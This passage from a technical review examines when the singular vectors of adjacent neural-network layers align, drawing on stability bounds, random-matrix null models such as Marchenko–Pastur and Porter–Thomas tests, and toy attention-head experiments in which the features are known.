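The group also proves that alignment cannot occur in linear networks with convolutional layers once the dataset is large compared with the number of free parameters in a layer. For example, a 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 greyscale image corresponds to a 784-by-784 matrix with nine free parameters. The theorem applies to this large matrix, which maps a whole image to a whole image. Heatmaps of convolutional networks normally use the much smaller flattened array of filter weights, so the theorem does not establish whether those arrays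 can align.

### What ReLUs and residual connections change

With a ReLU between the layers, gradient flow conserves only part of D. In a linear network, one can multiply W by any invertible matrix and W_next by its inverse without changing the output, and the conservation of D reflects this freedom. With a ReLU, the only continuous freedom left is to rescale individual neurons, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights. For a neuron without a bias, gradient flow therefore conserves the difference between the summed squares of its outgoing and incoming weights, which is the neuron's diagonal entry in D. The off-diagonal entries can change, and the singular vectors depend on them.

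Consider two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and outgoing weights (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length, so the diagonal of D is zero. The two tables of dot products are

W W^T = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

W_next^T W_next = [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

The first layer's strongest output direction is (1, 1)/√2, and the next layer's strongest input direction is (1, −1)/√2. These directions are orthogonal, even though the layers exactly satisfy the part of the balance condition that still holds with a ReLU.

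With a residual connection, a linear layer adds its result to its input, so the argument applies to I + W instead of W, where I is the identity matrix. For adjacent layers, a balanced start therefore aligns the singular vectors of I + W and I + W_next. These can differ considerably from the singular vectors of the weight matrices themselves. For W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], the leading output direction is (1, 0), but for I + W it is (0.85, 0.53), 32 degrees away.

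The original argument still applies inside some parts of a transformer. The OV matrix of an attention head is the product of two smaller matrices with no nonlinearity between them. If they have no biases and no other head shares them, gradient flow conserves the difference D for this pair exactly. This result concerns alignment between two factors of one head, whereas a heatmap usually compares different layers. These theorems give no reason to expect alignment between layers that are separated by nonlinearities and residual connections and trained with Adam from a random start, so researchers have to measure it.

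### Deep products with well-separated singular values

Haas and colleagues look for alignment without balancing by studying a network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero.

The analysis starts with random Gaussian weights and randomly chosen active channels. The logarithm of each leading singular value of the product of the layers changes roughly linearly with depth, at its own rate, so the ratio of each value to the next larger one shrinks towards zero. The second step is a proof that if A, the product of the later layers, has well-separated singular values, then for a wide class of matrices B the leading output directions of AB are close to those of A. Geometrically, A turns a sphere into a very elongated ellipsoid, and moderately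 distorting the sphere beforehand hardly changes the direction in which the ellipsoid points.

In untrained linear networks 128 channels wide, Haas and colleagues compared the output directions of the product of all layers with those of the product of the later half. Their score, which approaches 1 when matching directions line up in order, was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty.

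This result compares part of a product with the whole, so it does not show that adjacent weight matrices match. Take

A = [[100, 0], [0, 1]] and B = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

A's leading input direction is (1, 0), and B's leading output direction is (0.53, 0.85), 58 degrees away. An overlap heatmap of the pair would show a poor match in its top-left cell. But the product AB is [[100, 0], [1, 1]], and its leading output direction is within 0.6 degrees of A's, so the strong alignment that the theorem predicts is present even though the two matrices do not match. This alignment also arises in random networks, so it would not be evidence of learning. Haas and colleagues use separation and alignment as assumptions in an approximate description of training, but they do not prove that training preserves either.

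### When singular vectors are well defined

Individual singular vectors are not unique when singular values are equal, and they turn easily when the values are close. Compare

[[1, 0], [0, 0.99]] and [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 0.99]]

No entry differs by more than 0.01, but the leading singular vector turns by about 32 degrees. If the second singular value were 0.5 instead of 0.99, the same change would turn it by only 1.15 degrees.

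A classical bound explains the difference. Davis and Kahan proved it for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Wedin extended it to singular vectors. Suppose a change with largest singular value e affects a matrix. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the subspaces of the R leading directions before and after the change. If the gap σ_R − σ_(R+1) is larger than e, then

sin θ ≤ e ÷ (σ_R − σ_(R+1) − e)

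The bound holds on both the input and output sides. For singular values of 1 and 0.5 and a change of 0.01, the bound is 1.17 degrees, close to the actual angle. For singular values of 1 and 0.99 and the same change, the bound gives no guarantee because the gap between the values is no larger than the change.

Gaps tend to be small away from the top of the spectrum. In the earlier example of 100 singular values that fall as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, the first gap is 0.29, but the gap after the 60th, where the 90 per cent window ends, is about 0.001. The bound therefore hardly limits how much the window's subspace could move when the matrix changes by only a thousandth of the leading singular value. The window's size is just as sensitive to small changes. The first 59 directions leave out 10.1 per cent of the energy and the first 60 leave out 9.8 per cent, so a shift of just over 0.1 percentage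 points could change how many directions the window keeps.

The remedy is again to compare subspaces. A researcher can group nearly equal singular values into clusters and measure the principal angles between the subspace for a cluster in one layer and the subspace for a cluster in the next. To be stable, a subspace needs a gap only between its cluster's singular values and the rest, whereas an individual singular vector needs a gap between its own singular value and each neighboring one.

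The physical matrix of Liu and colleagues, whose columns are input channels, avoids part of the problem because multiplying the truncated factors back together gives the same matrix whichever basis the SVD routine returns inside the window. The output-realised matrices still depend on that basis because their columns are individual singular directions. The rule that assigns rows to groups by their dominant singular direction also depends on it.

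### Margins for rows, columns and pairs

Liu and colleagues then give conditions under which a partition survives a change. Each condition requires the margin in some comparison to be large enough that the change cannot reverse the result.

The row rule scores each output channel on each of the next layer's singular directions. Each score is the square of an entry in U_next S_next. Suppose that no entry changes by more than δ and that none exceeds B in absolute value before or after. Each score then changes by at most 2Bδ. A channel stays with its direction if

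winning score ≥ minimum score + 2Bδ

winning score − second score > 4Bδ

The factor in the second line is 4 because the highest score may fall by 2Bδ while a competing score rises by 2Bδ. The lemma does not account for any minimum lead that the grouping rule may require. If a channel must lead by μ to enter a group, it is guaranteed to stay there only if it leads by at least μ + 4Bδ.

In the worked example, the two output channels have entries (2, 0) and (0, 1), so their leads are 4 and 1. If no entry changes by more than 0.2, B is 2.2 and the required lead is 1.76, so only the first channel passes. Yet even after the worst such change, the second channel would have scores of 0.04 and 0.64 and would still belong to the same direction. The condition is cautious because it uses the largest entry anywhere in the table. It is also stated in terms of changes in U_next S_next, and a tiny change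 in the weights can produce a large δ when singular values nearly coincide.

For columns, let |M| be the size of the transport matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let η be an upper limit on the size of the change. The margin Γ is the energy of a group's weakest active column minus that of its strongest inactive column. The active columns stay the same if

Γ > 4|M|η + 2η²

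This theorem assumes that the row groups and the number of active columns stay fixed. The inequality does not rule out that a group will need an extra column if a researcher reapplies a 75 per cent threshold after the change.

The condition for pairs of groups uses the core margin m and the coherent overlap o. A change of size η can lower m by at most η and raise o by at most η. The overlap therefore stays below a third of the margin if

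m − 3o > 4η

The one-third threshold follows from how the gap between core and overlap is defined, not from measurements of networks. Requiring o to be less than half of m − o is the same as requiring it to be less than a third of m. Here m is the smallest nonzero singular value of the private blocks. A slight change can turn a zero singular value into a tiny positive one, which would become the new m if m were recomputed. The theorem avoids this by keeping the number of nonzero singular values fixed at its original level.

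Liu and colleagues combine the column and pair conditions into a single radius. The partition's column sets and its core, overlap and noise regions stay fixed under any change smaller than all of these quantities:

√(|M|² + Γ/2) − |M|, for every group

(m − 3o)/4, for every pair with a nonzero core margin

With input channels as columns, the worked example has a size of 5.88. Its groups give values of 1.05 and 0.22, and its pair gives 0.59. The radius is the smallest of these, 0.22, or about 4 per cent of the matrix's size. Replacing an active column would actually take a change of 1.33.

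The labels for individual channels need their own margins. If no row's core energy changes by more than δ, the SC rows stay the same when the lowest core energy among them exceeds the highest among the other rows by more than 2δ. The ST labels require each row's energy to be further from its threshold than the energy changes. The SA labels require the cosine between each row's pattern and the group's leading pattern to be further from its threshold than the cosine changes.

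A related theorem asks whether blocks in an unweighted heatmap survive weighting by strength. When the weighting multiplies whole rows and whole columns, each block energy changes by at most the factor

((largest row weight × largest column weight) ÷ (smallest row weight × smallest column weight))²

The worked example has row weights of 2 and 1 and column weights of 3 and 2, so the factor is 9. If both layers' strengths range over a factor of ten, the factor is 10,000, and the theorem puts almost no limit on the weighted heatmap. In the output-realised matrices, the next layer's strengths mix rows instead of just rescaling them. Liu and colleagues therefore also require a limit on how much the weighting mixes rows from different groups.

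### What the truncation bound guarantees

Most heatmaps use only the directions inside an effective-rank window, so researchers need to know how far the truncated matrix is from the full one. Liu and colleagues bound this error by the sum of two terms. The first is the next layer's largest singular value times the size of what the window discards from the current layer. The second is the current layer's largest singular value times the size of what the window discards from the next layer.

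Suppose both layers have a largest singular value s and total energy d, and the windows discard a share ε of each. The size of the error is then at most

2s√(εd)

The full matrix can be no larger than s√d, so the bound is 2√ε times the largest possible size of the matrix it describes.

| Energy discarded from each layer | Error bound relative to the largest possible full matrix |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
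| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 141% |
| 75% | 173% |

The bound is uninformative from 25 per cent upwards, because truncation projects the full matrix onto the chosen directions and so the error can never exceed the size of the full matrix. The smaller percentages are also optimistic. If the strong directions of the two layers match poorly, the full matrix is well below its largest possible size, and the same bound is a larger fraction of it.

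The error bound must be smaller than a partition's radius to guarantee that truncation leaves the partition unchanged. No group's Γ can exceed |M|² unless the group uses every column, so the radius is at most 22 per cent of the matrix's size. Under the same assumptions about the layers, the bound can be smaller than the radius only if the windows discard less than about 1.3 per cent of the energy. With eight groups, none of which uses every column, at least one holds no more than an eighth of the energy, which lowers the limit on discarded energy to about 0.02 per cent.

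Liu and colleagues publish heatmaps for windows labelled 25ER and 50ER. They describe both as retained-energy windows, with 50ER the larger, but give no formula for either in their account of the measurements. If the windows keep 25 and 50 per cent of the energy, they discard 75 and 50 per cent, and the bounds are 173 and 141 per cent, so the theorem would not support these heatmaps. If the numbers instead refer to the share of directions kept, the bounds depend on the spectrum. With 100 singular values that fall as 1/√i, the bound would be 103 per cent for 25 directions and 73 per cent for 50. With values that fall as 1/i, the bounds would be 27 and 16 per cent.

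Similar blocks appear in both windows, which the researchers take as a sign that the pattern does not depend on one cut-off. This evidence is empirical, and the bound does not predict it. In the version that multiplies the whole next layer by the current layer's chosen directions, part of the similarity also comes from the method itself, because widening the window adds columns without changing the existing ones. The two heatmaps are therefore not independent, but comparing them is still useful because the new columns can change the groups and the block energies.

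Researchers have both weight matrices, so instead of relying on the bound, they can multiply the matrices in full, subtract the truncated version and measure the actual error. This error may be far smaller than the bound, and they can compare it with the radius. Liu and colleagues ask for these numbers alongside any claim that a partition is stable.

### Stable partitions without meaning

A partition can have a large radius and still be uninformative. With singular directions as columns and a 75 per cent threshold, the core of the worked example holds only 7 per cent of the energy, but the radius is 0.69, three times that of the clean partition by input channels. One group uses both columns, so its column set cannot change, and the pair has no core margin to test. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the whole matrix is overlap and the radius is infinite.

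The theorems also apply to any table of numbers that satisfies the inequalities. Someone could write down a matrix with two widely separated blocks and certify its groups without training a network. Passing the test shows that small numerical changes would not alter the groups, but not that a group represents a property of the input or that the network uses it. A theorem can establish either of these only by assuming something about the features themselves, as the results of Franco and colleagues on attention heads do.

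## Patterns that random matrices produce

A partition that passes the stability tests may still have arisen by chance. To check this, researchers use a null model, in which they put random or shuffled matrices through the same procedure as the trained weights, with the same window, grouping rule and thresholds, and compare the results. Without this comparison, it is hard to know whether a cosine of 0.14 or a neat diagonal of blocks is unusual.

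### How closely random directions match

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Their squared cosine averages 1/n in n dimensions, because the n squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and all have the same average. In 768 dimensions, a common width for small transformers, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036.

Comparing 64 directions of one layer with 64 of the next fills 4,096 heatmap cells. If the directions are random, the largest cosine is usually near 0.14, almost four times the typical value.

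Principal angles have a much higher chance level, because the first one is the best match among all combinations of the directions in each window. For two random subspaces with k dimensions each, random-matrix theory puts the largest squared cosine near

4p(1 − p), where p = k/n

With k = 64 and n = 768, p is 1/12, the largest squared cosine is 0.31 and the largest cosine is 0.55. Once p reaches one half, the largest cosine is 1. The formula is exact only in the limit of large matrices, and the values for small windows are slightly lower.

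| Directions in each window, out of 768 | Largest single cosine expected by chance | Largest principal cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 192 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 384 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

A report that two layers "share a direction with cosine 0.8" could therefore describe a strong match or pure chance, depending on the window size. The average squared cosine over all the principal angles is less sensitive to a single chance match. For random subspaces of equal size, this average is p, or 8 per cent for windows of 64.

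### Blocks made by sorting

Suppose an 800-by-8 matrix is filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution. A researcher assigns each row to the column where its entry is largest in absolute value, then sorts the rows by assigned column. The heatmap now has eight bright blocks along its diagonal. On average, the selected entry holds 43 per cent of its row's energy and each of the other seven holds 8 per cent. Without the selection, every column would average 12.5 per cent.

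The same thing can happen with clustering. A simple form of spectral clustering splits a matrix's rows by the sign of their entries in the leading output singular vector, and its columns by the sign of their entries in the leading input singular vector. Applied to a 100-by-100 matrix of random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation one, this makes four blocks of about 2,500 cells each. The cells average about 0.12 in the two blocks where the signs agree and about −0.12 in the other two. The average of 2,500 such random numbers has a standard error of 0.02, so a standard test would put each block about six standard errors from zero. The test is invalid here because the clustering used the same numbers to choose the blocks.

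One remedy is to take the order from other data. If the researcher applied the order of the 800 rows to a fresh random matrix, the diagonal would fall back to 12.5 per cent. Ordering an unweighted overlap matrix by singular value is also safe, because the singular values of a matrix of normal random numbers are independent of its singular vectors. Researchers who need clustering can run the same routine on many random matrices and compare the contrast between blocks. The probability that the trained matrix would show more contrast than all of 99 random copies by chance is one in a hundred.

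### Choosing a control

An untrained copy of the network is the simplest control. It has the same layer shapes and goes through the same flattening, padding and normalisation, so it shows which patterns come from the architecture or software. It would also show the alignment that Haas and colleagues found in deep products of random matrices. But its singular values differ from those of the trained network, so the same energy threshold may keep a different number of directions. This changes the chance level of the principal angles. Comparing windows of equal dimension avoids the problem.

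Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix keeps the weights but randomises their positions, which is useful when a few weights are unusually large. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, mapped the weights more than four standard deviations from zero in the attention matrices of language models. Normally distributed noise would put about 1,060 such weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so the group disregarded isolated weights and looked for repeated bands along rows or columns. A shuffled copy would have the same number of large weights, but the bands would disappear. *Diffract* (2026) uses a randomised matrix to set the scale for separating unusually large singular values from noise.

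Shuffling also changes the singular values. To keep them, a researcher can replace W = U S V^T with Q₁ S Q₂^T, where Q₁ and Q₂ are random orthonormal matrices. Heatmaps weighted by singular value need this control because the singular values alone can produce a bright corner. If two layers each had 100 random directions, with singular values falling as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the nine cells in the top-left corner of the total-energy matrix would hold 69 per cent of the expected energy.

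Random vectors are not always a strict enough comparison. Two unrelated vectors whose entries are the absolute values of normal random numbers have a cosine of about 0.64 in high dimensions, because all their entries are positive. A test against random directions would count this as a strong match, even though the vectors share only a common sign. A stricter comparison shuffles the order of the hidden channels in just one of the two layers. Both matrices keep their singular values and the entries of their singular vectors, but channel 5 of one layer is no longer paired with channel 5 of the other. A match that remains after the shuffle, as this one would, doesn't depend on which channels connect.

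A fifth control is to fit a partition on one training run and test it on another. This tests whether the groups recur across runs, which a comparison with random matrices cannot show. Hidden channels have no fixed order, so channel 5 in one run need not correspond to channel 5 in the next, and the researcher has to match the channels first. A flexible matching routine can create similarity by itself, so the researcher should also run the same matching and test on random networks.

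### A graph of singular directions

*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) includes a null model in its comparison of layers. The paper represents a network as a graph whose nodes are singular directions, called spectral neurons, each with an input vector, an output vector and a singular value. An edge connects a node in one layer to a node in the next, and its weight is the squared cosine between the first node's output vector and the second node's input vector. The edge weights are the squared cells of the unweighted overlap matrix. They don't account for the nonlinearity, and they stay the same when all of a layer's weights are multiplied by a positive number.

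The test assumes that the two vectors are independent and random. Under this assumption, n times their squared cosine approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The researcher chooses what share of random edges to tolerate and draws only the edges above the corresponding threshold.

Meller and Berkouk first trained a small ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits. It had three hidden layers of 40 neurons each and reached 94 per cent accuracy. They set the threshold to admit 15 per cent of random edges, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.23. The graph has 3,600 possible edges, so about 540 would appear by chance. Individual edges are therefore weak evidence, because they would have needed a cosine threshold of about 0.51 to expect only one false edge among the 1,600 between two hidden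 layers.

The arrangement of the edges is stronger evidence. In the trained network but not the untrained one, the heaviest edges joined directions with large singular values, and the overlap matrix had a bright block in its top-left corner. The matrix's rows and columns were ordered by singular value, so sorting by cosine cannot explain the block. Removing the directions outside the block made test accuracy fluctuate by no more than about one percentage point.

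Meller and Berkouk measure the size of such a block by adding up the squared cosines in the first i rows and j columns and subtracting the chance level, ij/n. The block ends at the i and j where this excess is largest. They applied the measure to networks trained on images of clothing, averaging over 20 runs for each width. The block hardly grew as they widened the hidden layers, which suggests that the networks used a limited number of directions regardless of how many were available.

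The measure returns a block size for any matrix, including a random one. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, it recovered a known block until the added noise became too strong, after which the block size it returned fluctuated around 50. The squared cosines in a complete row or column of an orthonormal matrix add up to one, so the excess is zero at the far edges and random excesses tend to peak near the middle. A block of about half the matrix is therefore convincing only if its excess is larger than in random matrices.

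For convolutional layers, the edge weight is a sum of squares over the positions in the next layer's filter. With c channels, the chance average is 1/c, but summing over several positions makes the random values vary less. The 95th percentile of chance is 1.9 times the average for a 3-by-3 filter, compared with 3.8 times for an ordinary layer. Meller and Berkouk checked both distributions against simulated layers.

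They then examined VGG networks, image classifiers with up to 19 layers, trained on the ImageNet photographs. In all four sizes, the leading directions of several consecutive deep layers formed a connected line. They passed 1,000 images through a network and compared the response along each of the top 100 directions with the output of a standard edge detector. The response along the leading direction was the most similar, so they interpreted the line as a feature that traces the contours of objects. That interpretation rests on the images, because the test on the weights only rules out independent random directions. Directions that align only because their entries share a sign would also pass the test.

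VGG networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity during training, unexpectedly had significant connections between directions with the smallest singular values. In one pair of layers in VGG19, the matches formed three clear blocks, two of which had negligible singular values. Meller and Berkouk argued that deleting the neurons in these two blocks would not change the network's behaviour, and suggested that the blocks were traces of directions discarded during training. If so, a match can be far from random and still have no effect on the output.

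### The singular values of noise

Random matrices also have a characteristic range of singular values, described by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a large n-by-m matrix of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, where n is at least m, almost all the singular values lie between

σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m)

A 3,072-by-768 random matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has singular values from about 0.55 to 1.66. In a square matrix, the range starts at zero.

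Even a random matrix has strong and weak singular directions. In a large square one, the leading 18 per cent of directions hold half the energy and the leading 51 per cent hold 90 per cent. An effective-rank window that captures 90 per cent of the energy in about half the directions is therefore not evidence of learning.

Researchers often call the singular values inside the random range the bulk and those above it outliers, and they treat the outliers as candidates for learned structure. But an outlier can have a trivial cause. Suppose the entries of a 512-by-512 matrix are noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its largest singular value is near 45. Adding 0.1 to every entry produces an outlier near 61 that reflects only a nonzero average weight. In experiments with known features, some outliers also carry no signal about the target. Conversely, a real pattern can be too weak to produce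 an outlier. In the example above, a shift of less than about 0.044 would not produce a singular value separate from the bulk.

The upper edge also depends on how the researcher estimates the noise. Dewage and colleagues divide the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. With the standard edge formula, (1 + √γ)² times this estimate, about 1,290 singular values of a pure-noise 4,096-by-4,096 matrix count as outliers, and about 140 of a pure-noise 1,024-by-4,096 matrix.

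The group reports averages of 1,392 and 219 for the value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, which have these shapes. A value matrix is one of the two factors of an OV matrix. The group attributes the drop to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Random matrices would show a similar drop because of their shapes alone. Running random matrices of each shape through the estimator would distinguish between the two explanations.

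### Do the singular vectors look random?

Singular vectors, like singular values, can be tested for randomness. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length m approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. A small p-value means such a large gap would rarely occur by chance.

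In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) applied the test to image classifiers, from small networks to AlexNet and VGG19. Most singular vectors were indistinguishable from random ones, and the clear exceptions mostly belonged to the largest singular values. The spacing between neighbouring singular values also matched the predictions for random matrices. Both results supported a simple picture in which training adds a few strong directions to the noise left over from initialisation.

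Later that year, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) refined the test. The entries of a unit vector are not quite independent, because their squares must add up to one, so the researchers used simulations to correct for this. In one network, the vectors that departed from randomness were the top 14 per cent. They also set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and found that small ones contributed nothing to accuracy. For image networks, keeping only the leading directions seemed well justified.

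A network may still use a vector that passes the test. When the same group trained networks on images with random labels, removing intermediate singular values destroyed much of what the networks had memorised, although the corresponding vectors looked random. Thamm and colleagues found a similar problem in a network whose weights barely moved during training. All its singular vectors passed as random, but restoring one layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. The learned change was too small to detect against the initial noise. They recommended analysing the difference between the final and initial weights, which is possible only if the initial weights were saved.

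The test also depends on the channel coordinates. It can detect a vector concentrated on a few channels, but it will miss a learned direction whose entries happen to follow a normal distribution. This matters especially for the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary in principle.

### Structure among the smallest singular values

There were exceptions even in the early studies. Thamm and colleagues found non-random vectors at the smallest singular values in a network whose weights had changed a lot during training. They also found them in one convolutional layer, but considered that result less reliable because the matrix was small.

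Transformers commonly have singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, which is the range expected for a random matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) studied BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B and found values both above and below this range in several feed-forward matrices. Values can fall below the range only when a matrix is not square, because the range for a square matrix starts at zero. Training may have weakened the directions with these low values relative to the rest.

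The researchers then ran text through the models and calculated the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. For every input singular vector, they recorded its largest cosine with any of these directions. In one BERT matrix, this cosine exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped in between. The largest of 768 random cosines would be only about 0.12, so the singular vectors at both ends were related to the data. In Pythia, the singular vectors with large singular values began to match the inputs within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest values began to match much later.

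The researchers sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size, split them into tenths, and deleted one tenth at a time. Deleting the largest tenth damaged text prediction the most. But in the two feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting some of the middle tenths. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before training on a question-answering task made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy.

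The middle of the spectrum isn't always dispensable. When Dewage and colleagues removed randomly chosen singular values below their threshold for outliers in LLaMA-2-7B, matching the number above it, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 46 to 33 per cent. Removing 7,013 below-threshold values from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B reduced accuracy from 66 to 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. Removing all the values above the threshold in Mistral-7B also brought accuracy close to guessing, but these made up about a third of all the singular values in its attention matrices. The experiments show that both parts of the spectrum matter, but the comparison is across different models and doesn't establish how much more the outliers matter per direction.

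One reason may be that training also changes the bulk in large models. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, found that a stable bulk with a few outliers described convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image. Training on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, or on text reshaped the bulk itself. They suggest that the larger number of possible outputs is the cause, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The bulk-and-outliers description still fits some parts of language models. According to *How Does Attention Help?* (2026), GPT-2's table of token embeddings has a noise-like bulk and about 10 to 30 outliers. But that paper estimated the covariance for its null model from the same table, which makes a close fit easier to obtain.

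An effective-rank window is a poor filter for separating signal from noise in a transformer because it discards the smallest directions, including those that training has pushed below the random range. A heatmap limited to the window can still describe the strongest linear connections between two layers. To claim that the directions outside the window are noise, a researcher would have to compare both ends of the spectrum with those of random matrices of the same shape and measure the effect of removing those directions from the network.

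## Experiments in which the features are known

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features to compare with its singular vectors. Researchers can get closer to such a list by building small networks for tasks they designed. In a study presented at ICML in 2026, Franco and colleagues found that the singular vectors of a small attention head align with the features it uses. They chose favourable conditions, though, and other small networks show what happens when those conditions fail.

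### A toy model with an attention head

The model extends the small network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. It scales the direction of each feature present in an input by that feature's strength, adds the results to make a token vector, and then estimates the strengths from that vector.

Franco and colleagues added an attention head that compares a query token r with several key tokens s:

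score = r^T Ω s

Here Ω is the head's QK matrix, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The researchers plant a single pairing, in which a query that contains feature 0 should attend to keys that contain feature 1. The model learns the feature directions and the QK matrix together, and is trained to reduce both reconstruction error and attention error. Because the model contains both the feature directions and the QK matrix, the researchers can draw a heatmap of the cosines between every feature direction and every singular vector of the matrix.

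Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions settled into ten pairs of opposite directions. With a head that attends to one pair of features, the query and key features matched the leading singular vectors on their respective sides of the QK matrix, which had only one large singular value. These two features also became orthogonal to the other 18.

A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target scores falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores.

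The match developed one pair at a time. In a run with four pairs, the first query-side singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500, while the feature it matched hardly moved. The second singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the second feature turned abruptly. So training moved the weights towards the features and also rearranged the features.

The alignment persisted when the group varied the number of features from 10 to 30, the head's dimension from 4 to 10 and the relative weight of the two errors over two orders of magnitude. It broke down when each feature appeared in about 4 per cent of tokens or fewer. At that rate, a given pair of features occurs in roughly one query–key pair in 700, so the head has few examples to learn from. This limit matters because rare features are the ones networks tend to store in superposition.

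### One aligned feature or several

A single match is a fairly weak result because any direction can be a singular vector of some matrix, however the other features are arranged. Several matches at once are harder to obtain, since singular vectors are orthogonal and the matched features must therefore be close to orthogonal too.

A bright diagonal doesn't establish that the features are orthogonal, because features can be close to their own singular vectors while still overlapping considerably with one another. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, but if two singular vectors straddle them evenly, each feature is only 15 degrees from its own singular vector, a cosine of 0.97. Twenty features that all have cosines of 0.5 with one another could each have a cosine of 0.83 with its own singular vector and 0.13 with every other. Testing for orthogonality therefore also requires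 the cosines among the features themselves. Franco and colleagues plotted these separately and found that the features of interest had become orthogonal to the rest.

Even perfectly orthogonal features need not match singular vectors. In all of the group's experiments, each query feature of interest has one key feature as its partner. Suppose instead that a head has two orthogonal query features and two orthogonal key features, with these target scores:

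[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

A QK matrix can produce these scores exactly. Its singular vectors on each side are the normalised sum and difference of the two features, with strengths 3 and 1. Every feature has a cosine of 0.71 with both singular vectors on its side, so the heatmap is uniformly grey.

The planted targets in the toy model avoid this problem because they pair features one to one and mostly give each pair a different strength. The experiments show that training can recover such a pattern even when the model has more features than dimensions, but they don't test whether heads in language models pair their features this neatly.

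### What the theorems require

Franco and colleagues prove three theorems, each of which holds part of the model fixed. The first holds the features fixed and considers a head that attends to one pair, x1 in the query and y1 in the key. Each feature appears independently with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are at least two keys, and the features on each side span the whole space. The best QK matrix then has a single pair of singular vectors, which point along

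query side: Σ_X^−1 x1

key side: Σ_Y^−1 y1

Σ_X is the sum of x x^T over all the query features, and Σ_Y is the same sum for the key features. The attention targets in this theorem come from a reference head that already has these singular vectors, chosen as a linear stand-in for "attend only if both features are present". The theorem proves that the reference head is the unique optimum of training towards these targets.

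The inverse matrices matter when features overlap. If the only query features are x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0.8, 0.6), the query-side singular vector is (0.6, −0.8), which is orthogonal to x2 and has a cosine of only 0.6 with x1. This vector is a sensible detector for x1 because it lets the head respond to x1 and ignore x2, but it differs from the direction that represents x1 in the token. Multiplying the detector by Σ_X recovers the direction of x1, but this requires knowing how all the features are arranged, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

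The detector and the feature align perfectly when the features are isotropic, meaning that their squared components add up to the same total along every direction. Σ_X is then a multiple of the identity matrix.

The second theorem allows small departures from this. Let e_X and e_Y be the largest relative departures from an even spread on the two sides. Both must be below 1/2, and the quantity

τ = 4 e_X e_Y + 2 e_X + 2 e_Y

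must be below 1. The sine of the angle between each feature and its singular vector is then less than τ/(1 − τ). If both departures are 0.05, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. Once both exceed about 0.11, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

For GPT-2, the group used the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set, as a proxy for the features. They measured departures between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. A departure of 10 means that the features' total squared component along some direction is 11 times the average, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

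Alignment could still hold there, so the group tested it in the toy model. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along a random direction by amounts that covered the range in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between each feature and its best match among the ten singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even near the upper end of that range. A random direction in ten dimensions would average 0.61 by the same measure, so the result is above chance, but it is weaker evidence of alignment than a cosine of 0.75 with a singular vector chosen in advance. Correcting the singular vectors with Σ_X improved the match considerably.

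The third theorem concerns several features and holds the QK matrix fixed. It assumes that the first feature pair already matches the leading singular vectors, so only the second pair can rotate. The objective includes a penalty on the squared overlap between the two key features. If some arrangement with orthogonal key features achieves the lowest attention error, then the key features are orthogonal at every optimum. None of the theorems covers the case where weights and several features are learned together, so the evidence for that case comes from the toy experiments.

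### More features than singular vectors

A head's dimension limits the rank of its QK matrix, so a head with five dimensions can give at most five feature pairs their own singular directions. Franco and colleagues trained such heads on up to ten pairs. The pairs with the highest target scores kept their own directions, while those with the lowest shared the weakest direction. The head could not distinguish the pairs that shared a direction, so it could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. Heads with ten dimensions, trained on up to 20 pairs, showed the same pattern.

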